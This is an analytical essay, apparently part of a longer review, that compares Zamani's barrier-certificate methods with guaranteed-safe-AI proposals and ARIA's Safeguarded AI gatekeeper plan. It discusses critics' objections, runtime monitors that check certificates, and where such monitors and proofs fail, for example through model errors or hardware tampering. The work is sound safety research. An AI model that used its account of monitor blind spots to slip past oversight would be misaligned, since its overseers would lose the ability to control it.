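Dalrymple and colleagues don't place Zamani's methods on their scales. The levels in this table come from interpreting their definitions and applying them to his methods that start from known equations.

| Part | Guaranteed safe AI | Zamani's methods | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | All effects relevant to safety | Hand-written equations for one machine, with disturbances or noise | 3 |
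| Specification | Acceptable effects, possibly including a definition of harm | Safe and unsafe sets, or temporal logic | 3 |
| Verifier | A proof or quantitative bound | A search of a finite abstraction, or a barrier certificate | 9 |
| System | Any AI, including general-purpose AI | A controller, sometimes a neural network | Not graded |

The verifier is the component closest to Zamani's methods. A valid barrier certificate gives a sound bound relative to the equations, as level 9 requires. The certificate for the toy system is short enough to check by hand.

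The world model is harder to grade. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-built models at level 4 or 5, which seems too high by their own definitions. Level 4 requires a proof that the model's equations relate to fundamental physics in the same way that the grid in SCOTS relates to the vehicle's equations, and Zamani's papers give no such proof for their simple car models. But experts can audit these models, which suggests level 3.

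Neural certificates also resemble Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, because an untrusted search produces a candidate that must pass a separate check. But Zamani's checks rely on numerical software and often on an estimated Lipschitz bound, while Tegmark and Omohundro want a small checker for complete formal proofs. Such a checker would have rejected Prajna and Jadbabaie's faulty permissive condition from 2004, because the theorem based on it has no valid proof. It would not catch a wrong Lipschitz bound that a user entered as an assumption.

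### Guarantees from data

The world model is harder to identify when a method doesn't use the system's equations. Salamati and colleagues, for example, computed a certificate for a car from samples and a Lipschitz bound. The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows a set of world models, so one could take the set to be all systems that satisfy the bound and fit the samples. The guarantee would then depend on the bound being correct.

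In practice the samples may come from a simulator, which is then effectively the world model, and the certificate is a guarantee about the simulator. If the simulator were a trained black box, it would be at level 1.

The verifier falls between levels 8 and 9. The scenario bound is close to the definition of level 8, because it limits what may remain uncovered after N samples. The certificate for poisoned training data reaches only level 8. The car's certificate covers all states, but with only 90% confidence, whereas level 9 requires a sound bound.

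Dalrymple (2024) allows this type of evidence in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for a British research programme. He would accept records of random procedures that are "probably approximately correct", meaning that their error is small with high probability. The checker would compare the random numbers with a public source to stop an AI from picking favorable samples.

### Harm, people and general-purpose AI

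Zamani's methods start from specifications that engineers can write in terms of positions, temperatures and other measurable quantities. The harder specifications in the proposals have no counterpart in his work. Dalrymple's example is a limit on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unhurt if the AI had done nothing. This requires comparing two possible histories. HyperCertificates also compare several runs of a system, but someone would still have to define "injured" and model everything that might cause an injury.

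It is even harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because the effects of advice depend on countless facts about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and warn that a measurable substitute for harm may stop tracking real harm once a capable AI optimizes for it.

None of Zamani's test cases described earlier includes a model of human behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things a person might do and requiring safety in every case, without assigning probabilities. This is the same idea as the imaginary opponent in SCOTS. But if the list includes the possibility that any pedestrian could step into the road at any moment, the car may have to drive very slowly. If the list omits that possibility, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

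A short list of numbers can't describe the state of a general-purpose AI and its surroundings, because the AI can output text, code or plans whose effects spread through people and institutions. The proposals partly avoid this problem by checking the AI's outputs instead of the whole AI. Zamani's methods usually prove a controller safe in advance for all the states it may encounter. A verifier that checks one proposed action at a time has less to prove, but it must finish before the action is due and still needs a model of the action's effects.

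### Shared authors and sources

Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the most direct link between Zamani and the proposals. He co-wrote the 2024 paper with Dalrymple and others, and the 2026 survey of data-driven methods with Zamani. He also leads a project on certifying AI agents within Safeguarded AI, the programme Dalrymple designed for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

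The proposals draw on Zamani's field, but there is little sign that they draw on his own papers. Dalrymple and colleagues twice cite Paulo Tabuada's 2009 textbook on controlling hybrid systems through finite abstractions, once to support the point that safety specifications are routine in controller design. They cite nothing by Zamani. Dalrymple's plan for ARIA lists barrier certificates among the types of proof it would use, citing a 2007 paper by Prajna, Jadbabaie and George Pappas. The revised plan of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, also lists barrier functions. Its reading list includes a paper by Abate but none by Zamani, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page does not name him among the theory project leads.

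### ARIA changes course

ARIA has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI. Under Dalrymple's 2024 plan, the programme would build a "gatekeeper", an AI that lets another AI act only within agreed limits. Advanced AI models would help experts write world models and specifications, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify. A backup would take over when verification failed. Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate this in an area such as electricity grids, supply chains or clinical trials.

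He also had a political aim. If a demonstration convinced governments and companies that such systems were practical, they might agree to use superhuman AI only in this form. In his simplified model, cooperation becomes rational if the work takes less than 15 years and meanwhile yields more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme and moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant.

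ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The round was meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general chat interface. But according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". By May 2026 Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, was its director, and Dalrymple had become its technical adviser. Ammann says timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

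She chose cybersecurity first because the need is urgent and because formally verified software had withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter, in an earlier US military research programme. Proofs for larger systems used to take too much human work, which AI may now do. ARIA invited teams to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them, with applications open until 1 July 2026.

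The programme has thus moved from the physical systems Zamani studies toward the software proofs Tegmark is pursuing. Existing cyber-physical pilot projects can finish, and Ammann still intends to reach areas such as energy and medical devices as the tools mature. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and she has not decided whether to open another call for applications that year.

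## Objections about world models and scale, and the replies, 2024 to 2026

ARIA's shift toward software leaves open whether its original plan, which included proofs about the physical world, could have worked. Since 2024, critics of guaranteed safe AI have argued that it could not. They criticize the proposals of Dalrymple, Tegmark and Omohundro, not Zamani's work, but his methods are useful for testing their arguments because his models are explicit and small enough to examine.

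### Proofs about the wrong machine

A proof establishes facts about symbols. Those facts apply to a machine only to the extent that the symbols describe it accurately, which the proof cannot establish. One of the critics' examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified that certain bugs would not make the lander's software fail, but they did not verify the physics of the landing or rule out a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk. Similarly, developers of self-driving cars use formal methods on parts of the software, but no manufacturer sells a car with a proof that it will not crash.

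In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, applies the point to the framework of world model, specification and verifier. He says that with these three parts "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on threat modeling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

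The noisy toy system from earlier shows how badly a safety guarantee can fail when the model doesn't match the real machine. Its model is x' = x + u + w, and the control input u = −0.1x makes the state shrink by a tenth at each step. Suppose the real machine follows x' = 1.12x + u + w instead, so that under the same controller the state grows by 2% per step. Starting from 0.1, it passes the danger line at 1 after 117 steps even without noise. With normally distributed noise, the chance of reaching the unsafe region within those 117 steps is more than one half. The certificate's bound is 2.2%, because its proof, though correct, applies only to the original model.

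An engineer can allow for such errors by widening the model. The certificate B(x) = x² works for any growth factor between −1 and 1, so it doesn't matter whether the true factor is 0.9 or 0.95. Covering 1.02 as well requires raising the constant c from 0.0001 to 0.0405. The bound then passes 100% after 25 steps, which makes the guarantee useless even though it is now correct for the real machine.

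### What the proposers reply

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They answer that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right but incomplete. In the toy example, an auditor can see the coefficient in the model and measure it. Testing also relies on assumptions, but they are hidden. A self-driving car might cover a million miles safely, but relying on that record means assuming that human drivers will keep behaving the same way, and they might drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them.

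Proponents also cite bridges to show that a theory can prevent many failures without being perfect. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade as they came to understand the theory better. But this example supports good models with generous safety margins, which the critics also favor, more than it supports formal proofs.

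They also argue, less convincingly, that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible because many of the worst scenarios involve an AI that predicts the world well enough to carry out complicated plans with high reliability. However, such an AI needs to predict only the consequences of its own plan, and it can correct its course along the way, while a safety guarantee has to cover every route to harm. The AI's predictions may also come from a network that nobody can audit.

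Dalrymple and colleagues would also have the guarantee account for possible errors in the world model. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that the system is safe relative to the model for n steps, then one should believe that it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is 0.001 and 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

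The result therefore depends almost entirely on ε, which the proof does not supply. One could estimate ε by testing the model's predictions against what happens, but showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million independent trials without an error. The formula also treats each step as a new chance of error, given that none has occurred so far, but a model's errors often don't arise step by step. The coefficient in the toy system is wrong at every step or at none, so confidence in the result depends on confidence in the coefficient, however long the system runs.

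Some defenders of the proposals argue that the model could rest on fundamental physics instead of someone's judgment, because physicists already have equations that account for everything in ordinary life. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that current theories appear completely accurate in certain domains, but they name the immense computation required as a main obstacle to using them this way. In practice, engineers describe a car with approximate equations and fit the constants to measurements, as Zamani does in his car models.

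A model can also be correct but describe a different machine from the one in use. A buyer cannot easily check that every circuit in a DNA synthesizer matches its proof, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot check which program is answering. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose building systems from simple components, such as sensors and memory, that provably reveal tampering, but each of those proofs would need its own physical model.

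Guaranteed safe AI allows for bounds on the probability of harm, like those from Zamani's stochastic certificates, as well as promises that failures will never happen. Critics tend to overstate the proposals by treating them only as such promises, which they contrast with the rough estimates that engineers actually get. Tegmark and Omohundro do sometimes write that way. The two sides still disagree over whether anyone can justify the model behind a bound.

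### Checking the certificate while the machine runs

A partial remedy is to keep checking after the machine is in use. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check a neural certificate only in the region the machine is about to enter. If a grid needs 100 points per dimension and the machine has six state variables, checking the certificate everywhere takes a trillion points, while checking it along a single path takes about 100.

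Nobody knows the machine's path in advance, so the monitor built by Henzinger and colleagues computes a region that must contain the machine's next movements and checks all of it. This makes the saving smaller than the comparison suggests. The check has to finish before the next observation and look far enough ahead for a backup system to act, for example by stopping a vehicle. Henzinger and colleagues demonstrated the monitor on a satellite rendezvous task. But computing the region requires a sound model of the machine, so an error in the model can go undetected even if the monitor catches bad certificates.

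*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses no model and tracks the value of the certificate B as the machine runs. If the certificate is valid, B should not rise on average. The monitor keeps an evidence score that starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by 1 + λ times the change in B. It chooses λ from earlier changes only, and makes it larger when B has been rising. As long as the certificate is valid, the expected score never exceeds 1, so by a standard theorem the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm at a score of 20 and gives a false alarm in at most one run in twenty.

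Their simplest version, in which the score follows the value of B, is easy to try on the toy system with the wrong coefficient. That certificate lets x² rise by 0.0001 per step on average, so over a run of 117 steps the quantity to watch is x² plus 0.0001 for each remaining step. It starts at 0.0217, and the alarm goes off when it reaches twenty times that value. If the noise is zero throughout, this happens at step 96, leaving 21 steps to respond.

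In tests with valid certificates and α = 5%, the adaptive monitor raised an alarm in at most 0.9% of runs from any starting state. Cao and colleagues also tried two systems whose certificates were invalid, one because of a disturbance that began partway through the run and the other because training had produced a bad certificate. In both, about 80% of starting states led to alarms in more than 5% of runs.

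They then tested a robot arm whose controller is a large neural network that turns images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults, such as rotating its commands by 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force, and defined leaving a set workspace as unsafe. The arm left the workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. With an alarm that locked the joints, it left in 19. No alarms went off in the runs without faults. To get this result, they used a threshold that is lower early in the run, which raises the guaranteed upper limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the ordinary threshold, 40 runs would have been unsafe.

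In many of the remaining failures, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. Locking the joints also doesn't help the arm complete its tasks. The faulty arm completed 12 of 180 tasks without locking and 10 with it. An alarm is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction of danger. In the system with the added disturbance, 47% of runs raised an alarm, although none became unsafe.

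Monitoring of this kind suits Zamani's certificates, since Cao and colleagues say it extends to conditions that let the barrier function B rise a little. It helps much less with an AI that could do irreversible harm in a single action, because there would be no earlier small warnings to add up. A robot arm can also simply stop, unlike a moving car.

### Viruses and persuasion

Some dangers seem impossible to model. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating a human body infected with it. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. Hatfield-Dodds understands Tegmark and Omohundro to want DNA synthesizers to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

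Defenders reply that nobody proposed a proof that depends on a model of the human body. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesizer would have to be provably unable to make anything else. Proving this requires comparing sequences and modeling how someone might tamper with the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise list synthesizers that provably cannot make "certain pathogens" among the easier early targets.

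The complaint that critics attack a claim nobody made is only partly fair, because the same paper contains a far broader example. In that example, an AI verifies that the risk of harmful applications from any given sequence stays below a set limit. This requires a world model of how molecular structures relate to disease, which is close to what the critics say is infeasible.

The narrow version also has a drawback, because the board must still answer the hard question of which sequences are dangerous. A strict list would block much legitimate research on new sequences, while a looser one might permit harmless-looking fragments that someone could later join into a dangerous one.

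Zamani's field has always narrowed its problems in this way. For an artificial pancreas, one of his planned test cases, the specification can be that blood sugar stays within a range. The model then needs to cover only how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, rather than simulate the whole patient. This response still varies between patients and from day to day, but a doctor can measure it.

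Persuasion is harder to narrow. A chatbot's answer may end up in a private message or a politician's speech, and true statements can mislead out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues' other early targets are computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in certain places or for a limited time. These properties could limit who runs an AI and where, but not what it persuades people to believe or do.

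Software has the same divide. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's server, she would need a description of every server it might contact, including its bugs.

### A thousand rooms

The objection about scale applies most directly to Zamani's work. Samari and colleagues write that sum-of-squares methods can rarely handle more than 10 state variables. Related methods based on semidefinite programming become intractable beyond a few hundred. Grid-based methods, as described earlier, reach their limit with far fewer.

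Compositional methods avoid these limits by certifying the parts of a system separately and then proving that the connections between them satisfy a condition. Each part's certificate has an extra term for the influence of its neighbors. This term contains a gain, which measures how strongly an outside disturbance affects the part. The engineer collects the gains in a matrix and checks that its spectral radius, which measures how much it can amplify a disturbance in the long run, is below one. If this small-gain condition holds, the separate certificates combine into one for the whole system.

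Suppose two rooms share a wall, and the first passes on half of any disturbance it receives while the second passes on 0.8. A disturbance that goes around the loop comes back at 0.4 times its size and eventually dies out. The spectral radius is the square root of 0.4, about 0.63, so the condition holds. If the second room amplified disturbances by a factor of 2.5, they would come back 25% larger each time, and the condition would fail.

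*Compositional Construction of Control Barrier Certificates for Large-Scale Stochastic Switched Systems* (2020), which Zamani co-wrote, builds a single certificate for a network of 1,000 rooms and uses it to bound the probability that the network reaches an unsafe temperature. A grid with one state variable per room and 100 cells per variable would need 10²⁰⁰⁰ cells. Proving each room 99.9% safe on its own would not be enough, because a thousand risks of 0.1% can add up to 100%.

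The result covers a finite period. It requires the gains to satisfy a small-gain condition and the controllers, which switch between modes, to satisfy dwell-time conditions, which restrict how soon they may switch again. A related paper, *From Small-Gain Theory to Compositional Construction of Barrier Certificates* (2021), sets no limit on the number of parts. But Anand, Lavaei and Zamani (2021), in *Compositional Synthesis of Control Barrier Certificates for Networks of Stochastic Systems*, note that the small-gain condition is difficult to check systematically in large networks. They instead set up an optimization problem that searches for the separate certificates and controllers together, so that any solution satisfies the condition for combining them.

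Rooms are a favorable case for small-gain proofs because heat leaks slowly through walls. Among people and institutions, small disturbances often grow, as in a rumor or a bank run, where the feedback loop has a gain above one. If the model includes such loops, a small-gain proof should fail, and does, because the disturbances are a real danger.

Hatfield-Dodds considers even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far beyond what verification tools can handle. He adds that proofs which treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would be irrelevant to the actual model. Defenders of provably safe AI largely accept this for large language models, and propose checking the network's outputs instead of verifying the network itself. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention techniques that automatically divide an AI system into components and infer what each must guarantee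 to the others. These may help with a self-driving car, which has separate modules for perception and planning, but it is less clear how they would help with a single large network.

For systems whose equations are unknown, Samari and colleagues list networks with unknown and changing connections as an open problem. They also call for methods that work when sensors measure only part of the state, and for methods that handle noise in both the process and the measurements when that noise is correlated over time. Many existing data-driven methods still need exponentially many samples for each part of a system, so the parts have to be small. City streets and economies have all of these difficulties at once.

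### What faster proofs change

In 2024 the critics conceded that AI would get better at proving theorems, but they doubted that it would help in time with the world models and specifications. They argued that human experts had already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and measurement, so an AI at the level of a human expert would only add more experts. In their view, a breakthrough would take superintelligence, and it would be too late once that existed.

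Proof search has since advanced a great deal. On October 26, 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. It settles half of a Millennium Prize problem, but the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. On November 24 OpenAI proved how many operations it takes to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) that the number for n data points is about n times the square root of log n in the standard linear-circuit model, and that this proof is also machine-checked.

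These proofs make it much more plausible that AI could do the verifier's work. But both are about mathematical models, so neither is evidence for or against the critics' claim about modeling. Physicists trust Yang–Mills theory because its predictions agree with experiments, and a proof that the theory is well defined adds nothing to that evidence. The result on the Fourier transform is about the number of operations in an idealized circuit, while the time a real chip takes also depends on how it moves data.

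AI may well help with modeling in other ways. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as programs that people can read, and look for cases where two candidate specifications conflict. They expect the main difficulty will be making such models accurate. A convincing test would be whether an AI-written model of a messy physical system keeps predicting correctly after the system goes into use.

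Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he doubts that such software can replace general AI, because machine learning will remain better at some tasks and people will use it for them. He adds that people can trivially turn a tool into an agent by asking it what to do next, carrying out the answer, and repeating. Defenders again propose checking the outputs, which brings back the original objection about models.

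Making proofs easier to produce would help Zamani's methods, but only to a limited extent. A proof checker would have exposed the faulty condition in the original work on barrier certificates and the gap in the published proof for certificates from data, and AI could now make such checks routine. AI could also search for more complicated forms of certificate. But however good AI becomes at proving theorems, determining how an unknown system behaves between sampled states would still require more samples or a well-justified assumption.
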